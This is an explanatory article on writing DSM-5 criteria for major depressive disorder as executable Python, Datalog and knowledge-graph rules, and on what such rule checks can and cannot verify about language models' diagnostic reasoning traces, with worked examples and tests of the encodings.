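# Checking large language model diagnostic reasoning against DSM-5 criteria written as executable rules: what such checks can and cannot verify

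## What does it mean to check a model's diagnosis against DSM-5?

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), published by the American Psychiatric Association, is the handbook that clinicians in the United States and much of the world use to diagnose mental disorders. The fifth edition, DSM-5, appeared in 2013, and a text revision, DSM-5-TR, followed in 2022. For most disorders, the manual requires a minimum number of symptoms, a minimum duration, and the absence of certain other explanations. These requirements resemble a computer program, and some researchers have written them as one to check the diagnoses that artificial intelligence systems give.

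The 1952 and 1968 editions of DSM described each disorder in a general paragraph. DSM-III introduced explicit criteria in 1980 to improve reliability, meaning how often different clinicians reach the same diagnosis for the same patient. Salfi, Taylor and Chisolm, in *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, an entry in a Johns Hopkins clinical guide, write that the manual puts reliability first, "perhaps at the expense of validity", meaning whether its categories match real and separate diseases. DSM defines disorders by signs and symptoms, and for most of them no blood test or scan can settle a dispute. Checking a diagnosis against DSM-5 therefore means asking whether the patient fits the manual's definition, not whether psychiatrists drew that definition in the right place.

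The American Psychiatric Association's *What is the DSM?* divides the manual's contents into three parts: a classification with a code for each diagnosis, a criteria set for each disorder, and descriptive text on matters such as prevalence, course and cultural differences. A criteria set lists all the requirements for diagnosing one disorder, including the other conditions that a clinician may need to rule out. The association intends these sets for trained professionals, who apply them using a good deal of knowledge that the sets don't include. The 2022 revision clarified some criteria and added a new diagnosis, prolonged grief disorder. The association issued further changes to criteria and text in September 2025, so anyone who turns the manual into a program has to say which version they used.

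### The criteria for major depressive disorder

Major depressive disorder, or MDD, has a criteria set of a typical kind. In paraphrase, following SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Major Depressive Episode/Disorder Comparison* (2016), a table from a US government health agency, a patient has to meet all of these conditions:

1. At least five of nine symptoms occur during the same two weeks. The nine are depressed mood; loss of interest or pleasure; a marked change in weight or appetite; insomnia or excessive sleep; agitation or slowing that other people can see; fatigue; feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt; trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding; and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide.
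2. At least one of the five is a core symptom, meaning depressed mood or loss of interest.
3. The symptoms cause clinically significant distress, or they impair the person's work, social life or other important activities.
4. Neither a substance (a drug of abuse or a medicine) nor a medical condition such as an underactive thyroid is producing the symptoms.
5. A psychotic disorder, such as schizophrenia, does not explain the episode better.
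6. The person has never had a manic or hypomanic episode. These are periods of abnormally raised mood and energy, and hypomania is the milder form.

Each symptom has to be new or clearly worse than before. Most also have to last for most of the day, nearly every day, but changes in weight or appetite and thoughts of death do not. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reprints the revised wording, which keeps the same symptom count, two-week period and pair of core symptoms.

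The first two conditions can be checked by counting. Of the 256 possible combinations of five or more of the nine symptoms, 227 include a core symptom. Two patients who meet both conditions may share only one symptom. Conditions 4 to 6 are exclusion rules, and some of them involve further rules about time. For example, to tell MDD from schizoaffective disorder, a clinician has to establish whether psychotic symptoms persisted on their own for at least two weeks. This example comes from *MENTALBENCH* (2026), a set of test cases built from DSM-5 rules for 23 disorders.

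Unlike the other conditions, the sixth concerns past manic or hypomanic episodes. Conditions 1 to 4 define a major depressive episode, which can occur in more than one disorder. Someone who has had such an episode and a hypomanic one, but never a manic one, fits the definition of bipolar II disorder in SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Bipolar II Disorder Comparison* (2016). So two people with the same depression today can have different diagnoses because one of them had a few days of hypomania years ago.

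### What a model writes, and why its answer is not enough

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. It produces a diagnosis the same way it produces any other text. Many recent models first generate intermediate text, which raises the chance of a correct response. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) calls the units of this text "reasoning tokens" and the models that generate them automatically "large reasoning models". *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes such a model's output as a sequence of reasoning sentences followed by a final answer.

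A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes before or alongside its diagnosis to justify it. For a depressed patient, it might list the symptoms, note how long they have lasted, go through the exclusions and conclude that the patient has MDD. Anyone can inspect the trace, but it may not record how the model arrived at the answer. For this reason, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) uses the term "expressed" reasoning for the use of information and the justification that a reader can observe in a response.

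Most studies of psychiatric diagnosis by language models score only the answer, not the reasoning trace. Sarma and colleagues gave 106 teaching cases from a DSM-5-TR casebook to four models from OpenAI and Google, and counted a diagnosis as correct when it matched one that the case's author had assigned. OpenAI's o3-pro, a 2025 reasoning model, did best overall when an extra round of prompts made it compare its candidate diagnoses in pairs and drop the unnecessary ones. On average, it found 78% of the case authors' diagnoses, and 78% of the diagnoses it gave matched theirs. These figures are useful for comparing models. But because the prompt asked for only a list of diagnoses, they cannot show whether a model counted five symptoms and checked for past mania or just matched a sad story to the most common label for sad stories. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), a study of personality disorders,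 makes the same criticism of its field, arguing that outcome measures alone cannot show whether models reason as people do or "merely guess accurately".

The clearest counts of how often models give bad reasons for right answers come from outside psychiatry. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) had four fairly small open models answer questions from the Spanish medical residency examination and give a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. A larger model then graded the reasons against physicians' commentaries. Depending on the model, between 13% and 38% of the correct answers included an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. One model correctly chose lung cancer as the most likely cause of a patient's newly clubbed fingers, but rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the false ground that it does not usually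 cause clubbing. The percentages are probably somewhat high, because the grading model misread some reasons that contained a double negative, and no physician checked its work.

Medical calculation shows a similar gap. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) graded the choice of formula, the values taken from the patient's notes, the arithmetic and the final answer separately, and counted a response as correct only if all four were right. Under this scoring, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of that drop has nothing to do with reasoning, because the paper also replaced a 5% margin of error with a much tighter one and left out 108 faulty cases.

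Both studies used a language model as the grader. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided this by using artificial school mathematics problems, for which a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. They trained small models on valid solutions only. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid traces nearly always went together. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers had an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces had correct form and arithmetic, and their only errors were in which quantities a step used. The 31.6% figure can't be assumed to hold for large models diagnosing patients, but the method does apply to psychiatric diagnosis, because DSM-5 criteria are one of the few places in medicine where a program can do some of the same checking.

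There is, however, good reason to expect that strong models seldom pair a correct diagnosis with a very poor explanation. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten frontier models on both their diagnoses and their written reasoning, and the two scores never differed by three points or more in 3,033 pairings of a case with a model. This result doesn't rule out superficial pattern-matching, although the study concludes that it does. A response earned a high reasoning score by citing the relevant patient data and agreeing with an expert panel. A model that reached the right diagnosis by a shortcut could still write such a justification afterwards, a pattern that *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports in clinical questions.

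The remaining faults may lie in how a model handles alternative diagnoses. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models averaged 66.6% on diagnosis and 43.6% on weighing competing diagnoses, which was every model's weakest task. The criteria for MDD address alternatives through exclusion rules. A model that skips these rules can still name the right disorder for every patient to whom no exclusion applies.

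### From the patient to the diagnosis

A hypothetical patient helps show what a check can verify. For three weeks she has had depressed mood, insomnia, fatigue, poor concentration and excessive guilt, and she has missed work. Two years earlier she had six days of elated mood, when she needed little sleep, talked fast and overspent. Nobody has asked her about that period. A language model reads the notes of her interview and diagnoses major depressive disorder (MDD).

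Several things stand between this woman and that diagnosis, and each depends on the one before it.

| Stage | What it contains | In the constructed case |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Everything that is true of her | Three weeks of depression, and six days of elation two years ago |
| Record | What someone asked, heard and wrote down | The depression and the missed work |
| Findings | Single facts in a form that a rule can read | "Insomnia: present, three weeks", and four more symptoms like it |
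| Rule result | What the criteria return when a program applies them to the findings | She meets the criteria for MDD, if the program takes unrecorded exclusions as absent |
| Stated diagnosis | The model's conclusion | MDD |

Extraction turns the record into findings, and either a person or a model can do it. A rule check then takes the findings in the model's trace, applies the criteria to them as code, and compares the result with the model's stated diagnosis. MDD follows if the trace lists five symptoms, including a core symptom, with a sufficient duration and no exclusion. If the model diagnoses MDD but its trace lists only four symptoms, the diagnosis fails the check even if the prose is fluent.

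The check covers only the step from findings to diagnosis. It cannot detect that the clinician forgot a question in the interview, that the patient played something down, or that whoever extracted the findings mistook ordinary tiredness for a symptom. Research on the subject also tends to obscure these earlier steps. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found 29 studies of screening and diagnosis. Fourteen used existing data, thirteen used written or simulated cases, and only two were prospective, meaning that researchers collected information from people during the study. In a written case, the author has already chosen which facts to include.

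In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A rule check tests something close to validity, namely whether the diagnosis follows from the findings. A diagnosis can follow from the findings and still be wrong, or be right without following from them.

The model's diagnosis of MDD in the constructed patient follows from the recorded findings but may still be wrong. Her five symptoms include depressed mood, have lasted longer than two weeks, and have kept her from work. But she also had six days of less need for sleep, fast talk and overspending. According to the medical reference site MDCalc, a hypomanic episode requires at least four consecutive days of raised mood and energy with three or more further symptoms, while a manic episode requires a week or a hospital stay. UMass Amherst's *Bipolar and Related Disorders*,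 a university textbook, adds that hypomania is not severe enough to cause impairment. If her energy was also raised and the episode caused no impairment, her history points to bipolar II disorder, and the sixth condition rules out MDD. The rules would have returned a different result if someone had asked her about the episode and recorded it.

A diagnosis can also be correct when the argument for it fails the check. Yuan, Tamo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis*, wrote DSM-5 criteria as executable functions and used them in scoring models' reasoning. In one of their cases, a model diagnosed MDD on four symptoms, none of them a core symptom. The check rightly rejects that argument, because DSM-5 requires at least five symptoms, including at least one core symptom. The patient might still have MDD if the model overlooked a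 symptom or if one never came up in the interview.

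## How is a set of DSM-5 criteria written as a program?

A program can use two short tests to reject a diagnosis of MDD based on four symptoms, none of them a core symptom. The other criteria are harder to program because the symptoms must occur during the same period and one exclusion depends on episodes that may have happened years earlier. The short Python program below illustrates the main conditions but omits some details, which the text points out.

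### Findings and the nine symptoms

The program's input is a list of findings about a patient. Each finding has a name, a present or absent label, a first and last day, and a source. For the constructed patient with three weeks of depression, day 1 is the day her symptoms began and day 21 is the day of the interview. Suppose she missed work in the third week.

```python
from collections import namedtuple
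Finding = namedtuple("Finding", "name present start end source")

notes = [
    Finding("depressed mood",     True,  1, 21, "patient"),
    Finding("insomnia",           True,  1, 21, "patient"),
    Finding("fatigue",            True,  1, 21, "patient"),
    Finding("poor concentration", True,  1, 21, "patient"),
    Finding("excessive guilt",    True,  1, 21, "patient"),
    Finding("missed work",        True, 15, 21, "patient"),
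]
```

The source of a finding shows who supplied it, and for one symptom it can affect the result. According to the criteria text reprinted in *Major Depressive Disorder*, agitation or slowing counts only if other people can observe it. A patient's own report of restlessness is not enough, so a fuller program would check the source before counting the symptom.

Several of the manual's nine symptoms name more than one thing. "Insomnia or hypersomnia" is a single item, and so is "psychomotor agitation or retardation". The program therefore needs a table that says which findings belong to which item:

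```python
DEPRESSIVE = {
    "mood":     {"depressed mood", "hopelessness"},
    "interest": {"loss of interest"},
    "weight":   {"weight loss", "weight gain", "low appetite", "high appetite"},
    "sleep":    {"insomnia", "excessive sleep"},
    "movement": {"agitation", "slowing"},
    "energy":   {"fatigue"},
    "worth":    {"worthlessness", "excessive guilt"},
    "thinking": {"poor concentration", "indecision"},
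    "death":    {"thoughts of death", "suicidal thoughts", "suicide attempt"},
}
OCCASIONAL = {"weight loss", "weight gain", "thoughts of death",
              "suicidal thoughts", "suicide attempt"}
```

The second list holds the findings that do not have to be present nearly every day.

### Symptoms that coincide

DSM-5 requires five symptoms during the same two weeks, so adding up everything in the notes would be wrong. Take someone who has depressed mood and fatigue for five weeks, insomnia and guilt in the first two weeks only, and poor concentration in the last two weeks only. That makes five symptoms, each lasting at least two weeks, but never more than four in any one fortnight. The program has to look at one 14-day window at a time:

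```python
def counts(f, first, last):
    if f.name in OCCASIONAL:                # any day in the window
        return f.present and f.start <= last and f.end >= first
    return f.present and f.start <= first and f.end >= last   # every day

def items(findings, groups, first, length):
    last = first + length - 1
    return {item for item, names in groups.items()
            if any(f.name in names and counts(f, first, last)
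                   for f in findings)}
```

The function `items` returns the items that count in a window, and it returns each item once, however many findings support it.

A simpler program can sometimes omit dates. Kim and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, store each symptom with a number of weeks and test each number separately. If every symptom is still present at the interview and has lasted at least two weeks, all of them must have been present together for the last two weeks. This shortcut fails for past episodes, which matter for telling MDD from bipolar disorder.

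The remaining conditions for an episode are an impairment test and a test for other causes:

```python
def recorded(findings, names):
    return any(f.present and f.name in names for f in findings)

def depressive_episode(findings, first):
    found = items(findings, DEPRESSIVE, first, 14)
    return (len(found) >= 5
            and len(found & {"mood", "interest"}) >= 1
            and recorded(findings, {"distress", "missed work"})
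            and not recorded(findings, {"substance cause", "medical cause"}))
```

The last two tests ignore dates, so work missed ten years ago would count as impairment. A fuller version would tie both tests to the episode. It would also deal with medical causes in two places, as the manual does. An illness that explains the whole episode rules it out, while one that explains a single symptom only removes that symptom from the count. If anaemia clearly accounts for the constructed patient's fatigue, she has four symptoms left, which is too few for an episode.

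### Exclusions that call other rules

The function above covers only the depressive episode, so the rule for MDD still needs the two remaining exclusions. The program can look up a psychotic explanation as a single yes-or-no finding. For past mania or hypomania, it can work out the answer from the symptoms:

```python
HIGH = {
    "elation":     {"elated mood"},
    "high energy": {"raised energy"},
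    "self-esteem": {"inflated self-esteem"},
    "sleep need":  {"less need for sleep"},
    "talk":        {"fast talk"},
    "thoughts":    {"racing thoughts"},
    "attention":   {"distractibility"},
    "activity":    {"more activity", "agitation"},
    "risk":        {"overspending", "other risky behaviour"},
}

def high_episode(findings, first):          # hypomanic or manic
    found = items(findings, HIGH, first, 4)
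    return {"elation", "high energy"} <= found and len(found) >= 5

def mdd(findings, days):
    return (any(depressive_episode(findings, d) for d in days)
            and not recorded(findings, {"psychotic disorder explains it"})
            and not any(high_episode(findings, d) for d in days))
```

Here `days` is every day the record covers, including the distant past. The test for a high episode uses the minimum duration for hypomania, so it misses a manic episode that put someone in hospital after two days. It also leaves out irritable mood, which can replace elation but then needs four further symptoms. The program also omits the exception that past high episodes do not rule out MDD if drugs or another illness caused all of them.

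Keeping the depressive episode as its own function lets other rules reuse it and avoids circular calls. A rule for bipolar II disorder can call the same two episode functions as the rule for MDD, but it requires both to be true, whereas MDD requires the high episode to be false. The separate function matters even more for schizoaffective disorder, whose criteria require a major mood episode alongside symptoms of schizophrenia. MDD in turn has to exclude schizoaffective disorder. If the rule for schizoaffective disorder called `mdd` instead of `depressive_episode`, and `mdd` called that rule to check the exclusion, the two functions would call each other without end.

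Agitation appears in both symptom tables, so the same finding can count towards a depressive episode and towards a manic or hypomanic one. Only the other symptoms and the dates distinguish the two.

### Running the constructed patient

The middle column below gives the result for the notes as written. The right-hand column gives the result after adding six days of elation two years earlier and assuming that the patient, when asked, also reports raised energy.

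| Value | Notes as they stand | With the six days added |
|---|---|---|
| Items in days 1 to 14 | mood, sleep, energy, worth, thinking | the same |
| At least five items | true (5) | true (5) |
| At least one core symptom | true (mood) | true (mood) |
| 14-day windows that pass both tests | 8, starting on days 1 to 8 | the same 8 |
| Distress or impairment | true (missed work) | true (missed work) |
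| Substance or medical cause recorded | false | false |
| **Major depressive episode** | **true** | **true** |
| Psychotic explanation recorded | false | false |
| Items in the best four-day high window | none | elation, high energy, sleep need, talk, risk |
| 4-day windows that pass | 0 | 3 |
| **Manic or hypomanic episode** | **false** | **true** |
| **MDD** | **true** | **false** |

She only just meets the criteria in both cases. If any one of her five depressive symptoms were removed, she would not have a depressive episode, and if the raised energy were removed, the six days would no longer count as hypomania and the program would return MDD again. The program has no value for "unknown", so "false" for a medical cause means only that nobody recorded one.

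### Choices that the manual leaves open

Writing the program also requires decisions that DSM-5 leaves open. The most important is how to interpret "nearly every day". The code above requires a symptom on all 14 days. SAMHSA interprets the phrase just as strictly, paraphrasing it as "daily" for at least two weeks in a row.

The Patient Health Questionnaire, a common screening tool, uses a much looser test. The eight-question version counts a symptom if it was present on more than half the days, according to *PHQ-8 Days*. The nine-question version does the same, but counts suicidal thoughts if they were present at all, according to *Post-traumatic stress disorder and depression prevalence and associated risk factors*, a study of disaster relief workers in Japan. The highest answer on the questionnaire is "nearly every day", but a symptom already counts at the answer below it. That may suit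 screening, which is meant to find people who need a proper interview, but it is hard to defend as a reading of the manual's words.

Suppose a patient has depressed mood, fatigue, poor concentration and guilt on all 14 days, and insomnia on nine nights out of the 14. She is impaired and no exclusion applies. The result depends on one number:

| Meaning of "nearly every day" | Days required out of 14 | Symptoms that count | Result |
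|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 14 | 4 | no MDD |
| All but two days | 12 | 4 | no MDD |
| More than half the days | 8 | 5 | MDD |

To run the two looser readings, the program would also need a different kind of finding, because a first and last day cannot represent nine nights scattered over two weeks. The encoder has to choose the kind of finding before anyone extracts findings from a record. The manual does at least state the length of the window, although *Problematic features of episode-based definitions of depression* points out that this cutoff separates an episode of 13 days from one of 14 and treats an episode of 14 days like one of a year.

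SAMHSA's paraphrase differs from the manual's wording in two other places. It applies "most of the day" to nearly all the symptoms, but the manual applies it only to depressed mood and loss of interest. It also exempts both weight and appetite changes from the daily requirement, while the manual exempts only weight change. The code here follows the manual on appetite but doesn't check how much of the day any symptom lasts.

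The wording is clearer on agitation and slowing, which DSM-5 lists under one number, so a patient with both has one symptom. A program that stores them as separate symptoms and adds everything up would diagnose MDD in someone with depressed mood, insomnia, fatigue, agitation and slowing, who has only four symptoms. The wording is less clear on symptoms that alternate. A patient who sleeps badly for one week and too much the next arguably has "insomnia or hypersomnia nearly every day", but the code above doesn't count the symptom because neither is present on all 14 days.

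Published encodings differ in how they treat hopelessness. The criteria text gives feeling hopeless as an example of depressed mood. Uher, Payne and colleagues note in *Major depressive disorder in DSM-5* that this small change of wording from the previous edition widened a core symptom. The manual's wording favours counting hopelessness, as the table above does. Strasser-Kirchweger, Kutil and colleagues (2026) treat it as irrelevant to MDD in *Machine-actionable criteria chart the symptom space of mental disorders*. If a patient feels hopeless but not sad, has kept her interests and has four other symptoms, that decision removes her only core symptom, so she loses the diagnosis.

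### Rules as lists and as logic

Functions handle dates and windows well, but a clinician who wants to check the criteria has to read Python. Kutil, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Profile Generators*, reduce each criterion to a list of symptoms and a few numbers, which a small fixed set of functions then interprets. In their format, the symptom criterion for MDD looks roughly like this:

```python
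[ [{"depressed mood"}, {"loss of interest"}],            # core symptoms
  [{"insomnia", "excessive sleep"}, {"agitation", "slowing"},
   ...],                                                 # the other items
  (1, 0, 5) ]
```

The numbers mean at least one item from the first list, no minimum from the second, and at least five in all. Symptoms inside the same braces count once, so the rule explicitly treats agitation and slowing as one symptom. The same pattern with (1, 0, 2) gives the main symptom criterion for schizophrenia, which requires at least two of five items, including at least one of delusions, hallucinations or disorganized speech.

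Kutil and colleagues built the format to generate every combination of symptoms that satisfies a disorder's criteria. The number for persistent depressive disorder is easy to reproduce. The criteria require at least two of six items. Four of the items name a pair of symptoms, and the other two name one symptom each. A pair can be absent in one way and present in three (either symptom alone or both), so there are 4⁴ × 2² = 1,024 combinations. Fifteen of them contain fewer than two items, which leaves 1,009. The code also requires at least one of six forms of distress or impairment, which allows 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations. Multiplying 1,009 by 63 gives the published total of 63,567.

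MDD has 1,376,583,579 combinations by this method, compared with 227 when each of the nine items counts as one unit. The larger number mostly reflects how finely the encoders divided the items. A rule check doesn't have to list the combinations, because it tests one patient at a time. Kutil and colleagues wanted them in order to measure how similar disorders are.

This simple format leaves judgements about duration and history to whoever supplies the findings. Their code for persistent depressive disorder, for example, contains the item `duration_at_least_2_years`, and its exclusions are items such as `no_past_manic_episodes`. The program never compares two dates or examines a past episode. Strasser-Kirchweger and colleagues, who use the same format, also store durations as extra symptoms, even though duration is the main thing that separates schizophrenia (at least six months) from schizophreniform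 disorder (one to six months) in their analysis.

A symptom shared by two disorders can have a different name in the code for each. Fatigue has the same name in persistent depressive disorder and generalized anxiety disorder, but persistent depressive disorder has `poor_concentration` and `insomnia` where generalized anxiety disorder has `difficulty_concentrating` and `sleep_disturbance`. A program that compares names treats these as unrelated, so a patient's insomnia would count towards only one disorder unless someone adds a list of equivalents. Strasser-Kirchweger and colleagues had to align such terms by hand before they could compare DSM-5 disorders with long COVID.

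Logic programs are a middle way. The programmer states what has to be true, and a separate engine works out which conclusions follow. In Datalog, the logic language that Kim and Wang use, the top of the MDD rule might read:

```
Episode(p, d) :- ItemCount(p, d, n), n >= 5, Core(p, d),
                 Impaired(p), !OtherCause(p).
MDD(p)        :- Episode(p, _), !HighEpisode(p, _), !Psychotic(p).
```

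The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and an exclamation mark means "not". Under the second rule, patient p has MDD if p has had a depressive episode, has never had a high one, and has no psychotic disorder that explains it better. The rule roughly follows the manual's order, and each line can be understood on its own. Counting is clumsier than in Python because Kim and Wang need one rule to count a patient's core symptoms and another to set the count to zero when there are none.

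### MentalKG, a graph of 23 disorders

A knowledge graph stores the criteria as linked records instead of instructions. The largest example for DSM-5 among the systems discussed here is MentalKG, which *MENTALBENCH* uses to generate its test cases. It has four types of node:

| Node type | Number | What each node stores | Example for MDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disorder | 23 | Shortest and longest duration, impairment, stressful or traumatic events, additional requirements | Impairment required; all other fields empty or false |
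| Symptom group | 23 | Duration, impairment, minimum number of symptoms, core symptoms | "Depressive Episode": two weeks, impairment, five symptoms, one core symptom |
| Symptom | 84 | Description, category, and subtypes that show how it may appear | "Loss of Interest", with subtypes such as social withdrawal and loss of motivation |
| Differential diagnosis | 87 | What raises the question, the key difference, and the rules that decide it | MDD or bipolar I disorder, when a depressed patient has manic symptoms |

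The graph has 67 edges, or links, for mandatory requirements, 91 that place one entity within another, and 174 for differential diagnosis, the choice between disorders that look alike. Each differential node uses two of these 174 edges to connect a suspected disorder to an alternative, so there are 87 such nodes. Because it matters which disorder is the suspected one, 23 disorders allow 506 pairs, of which the graph covers 87.

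This design suits the parts of DSM-5 that several disorders share. The depressive episode is one node, and MDD, bipolar I and bipolar II all link to it, so a correction to it applies to all three. A program can also find every disorder that involves a given symptom by following the symptom's links, whereas with functions it would have to search the code. Sharing can also cause problems. Hopelessness was at first a subtype of depressed mood, but the experts made it a separate symptom because persistent depressive disorder lists it separately. A patient who reports only hopelessness now counts as having depressed mood under the MDD criteria only if the graph or the program restores the connection.

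The MDD node contains no exclusion for past mania. The graph stores that information as sentences in the nodes that compare MDD with the bipolar disorders. For instance, the rule for MDD against bipolar I in effect allows manic-like symptoms as long as they fall short of the criteria and the patient has no history of mania. A program can compare a symptom count with a stored threshold of 5, but someone has to turn a sentence into code before a program can run it, or a language model has to interpret the sentence for each case.

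Mistakes in text fields can also go unnoticed. In the published example that separates MDD from adjustment disorder, a reaction to stress that falls short of a depressive episode, the "key difference" is about meeting the criteria for a manic episode. This text seems to come from the bipolar entry by mistake, since the deciding rules beside it are correctly about stress and depressive symptoms. A function that tested for mania here would give visibly wrong answers, but a wrong sentence in a database can remain until somebody reads it.

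Timing is simpler in the graph than in the Python program. The graph applies the two-week requirement to the symptom group as a whole, and the test cases built from it give one duration for all the symptoms in a group, such as four depressive symptoms "for five months". This works for those cases because their symptoms coincide by design. It would not rule out the patient above whose five symptoms never occurred in the same two weeks.

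Researchers have to write more code to apply the graph to a patient. Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DIPSY*, wrote such code for interviews between language models and simulated patients. After each answer, a model marks symptoms as confirmed or denied and leaves the rest as unknown. Ordinary code then ranks the disorders by likelihood, which is high if every mandatory symptom group reaches its minimum count, moderate if the patient has confirmed at least one mandatory symptom, and low if the patient has confirmed only optional symptoms. If the patient denies a mandatory symptom, the code excludes the disorder.

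That last step needs care with MDD, because either core symptom is enough. A patient who denies depressed mood may still have lost interest in everything, so the program should exclude MDD only if the patient denies both symptoms. Shin and colleagues use a language model instead of code to check duration, impairment and the other requirements outside the symptom lists. It compares the interviewing model's final checklist with the graph's requirements and marks each one as met or unmet.

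## How can one tell that the program says what the manual says?

Anyone who writes a criteria set as code can misread a sentence or mistype a number, and the mistake then affects every trace the program checks. A tester can look for such mistakes in the MDD symptom count by trying every possible input, because there are few of them.

### Testing all 512 combinations

Nine symptoms, each present or absent, make 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Half of them, 256, contain at least five symptoms (126 with exactly five, 84 with six, 36 with seven, 9 with eight and 1 with all nine). A combination without a core symptom has to draw its five or more symptoms from the other seven, which is possible in 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 ways. That leaves 227 combinations that a correct program must accept and 285 that it must reject. The following loop tries all of them on the `depressive_episode` function of the Python program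 above, with every symptom lasting 14 days and distress present:

```python
from itertools import product

ONE_PER_ITEM = ["depressed mood", "loss of interest", "weight loss",
                "insomnia", "slowing", "fatigue", "excessive guilt",
                "poor concentration", "thoughts of death"]
accepted = 0
for answers in product([True, False], repeat=9):
    case = [Finding(name, yes, 1, 14, "test")
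            for name, yes in zip(ONE_PER_ITEM, answers)]
    case.append(Finding("distress", True, 1, 14, "test"))
    accepted += depressive_episode(case, 1)
print(accepted)                             # 227
```

Most simple slips change the total:

| What the program does | Combinations it accepts |
|---|---|
| Follows the manual | 227 |
| Forgets the core symptom | 256 |
| Requires more than five symptoms instead of at least five | 122 |
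| Requires both core symptoms | 99 |
| Requires a core symptom and five others | 87 |
| Treats fatigue as a core symptom in place of loss of interest | 227 |

The mistake about fatigue leaves the total number of accepted combinations unchanged, but the program wrongly accepts 22 combinations and wrongly rejects another 22. A tester therefore needs the right answer for each combination as well as the total. One way to get these answers is to have a second person program the rule from the manual without seeing the first program, then check the manual wherever the two programs disagree. If both people misread the manual in the same way, this comparison won't reveal the error.

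The other conditions for MDD add little work. Impairment, a substance or medical cause, a psychotic explanation and a past manic or hypomanic episode are four more yes-or-no inputs, which raise the number of combinations to 2¹³ = 8,192. A correct program still accepts only 227 of them.

Because these tests use one finding for each of the nine items, they miss mistakes in how the program groups findings into items. If agitation and slowing are separate inputs, there are 1,024 possible combinations of findings, and a correct program accepts 509 of them. A program that counts the two as separate symptoms accepts 545, including 36 that have only four of the manual's symptoms.

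Testing every possible case is impossible once the program has to track dates. Recording nine symptoms on each of 14 days takes 126 yes-or-no values, which can be combined in about 8.5 × 10³⁷ ways. Testers can instead pick cases on either side of each limit, such as depression for 13 days and for 14, or elation for three days and for four. They should also include a patient like the one above whose five symptoms never all coincide. Testing cannot determine how many days "nearly every day" means, because the tester has to decide that before writing the expected answer.

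### Generating every combination that satisfies a diagnosis

Strasser-Kirchweger and colleagues started from criteria that expert annotators had translated by hand into the list format described above, and generated every combination that satisfies them, rather than trying inputs on a rule. They wanted to find out whether the manual's disorders are logically distinct, but the counts of combinations also help to check the encoding.

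For MDD, the symptom criterion alone gives more than seven million combinations. One can work out roughly how these grow to the published total of 1,376,583,579. Suppose the encoders divided the nine items into 23 smaller symptoms: one for depressed mood, two for interest and pleasure, four for weight and appetite, four for thoughts of death and suicide, three for worthlessness and guilt, three for thinking, and two each for sleep, movement and energy. The symptom criterion then has 7,283,511 combinations. Multiplying by the 63 combinations of distress or impairment gives 458,861,193, exactly a third of the published total.

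The missing factor of three seems to come from the exclusion of past manic and hypomanic episodes. Kutil and colleagues encode the other two exclusions as fixed requirements, but encode this one as a minimum number of items from a set. "At least one of two" produces three combinations. If the two items are "no past mania" and "no past hypomania", the rule is too loose, because DSM-5 requires both. The constructed patient with six days of elation would then pass this exclusion, since she was never manic. The second item may instead be the manual's exception for episodes caused by drugs or illness, in which case the rule is sound but one of the three combinations contradicts itself. A reviewer can't tell from the total which reading is correct, but can use it to find the line that needs checking.

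Schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and schizophreniform disorder use the same list of psychotic symptoms, but the smaller counts suggest that the encoders probably divided it differently for schizophreniform disorder. Schizoaffective disorder has 53 combinations and schizophrenia has 371, which is 7 × 53, as one would expect from a shared list. Schizophreniform disorder has 75, which is not a multiple of 53. It is 3 × 25, and the list would give 25 combinations if disorganized and catatonic behaviour were treated as one symptom instead of two.

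Strasser-Kirchweger and colleagues test whether two disorders are distinct by checking whether any combination of symptoms satisfies both, and whether a combination that is enough for one is contained in a combination for the other. They also score the similarity of two combinations by dividing the number of shared symptoms by the square root of the product of the combinations' sizes. Identical combinations score 1, and combinations with no symptoms in common score 0.

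Schizophrenia and schizophreniform disorder pass both tests. Their most similar combinations score 0.80, the same as two combinations of five symptoms that share four. These disorders differ mainly in their stored durations, so the result mostly confirms that the encoders included them. Kutil and colleagues report highest scores of 0.76 for MDD and persistent depressive disorder, 0.48 for MDD and generalized anxiety disorder, and 0.14 for MDD and panic disorder. Persistent depressive disorder and generalized anxiety disorder score 0.52, which is probably too low because of the mismatched symptom names mentioned above.

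The most striking overlap is between MDD and long COVID. A 2024 definition of long COVID from the US National Academies accepts even a single symptom from a list that includes fatigue, difficulty concentrating and disturbed sleep. Strasser-Kirchweger and colleagues found no long COVID symptom combination identical to one for any of the nine DSM-5 disorders they compared, but 94% of the MDD combinations also satisfied the symptom part of the long COVID definition. The figure is high largely because one shared symptom is enough. If the two conditions share four symptoms, as the published counts suggest, only about one MDD combination in 16 lacks all four. The 94% is not an estimate of how many depressed people would qualify, because every combination counts equally, however rare it is among patients.

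### When a language model writes the rules

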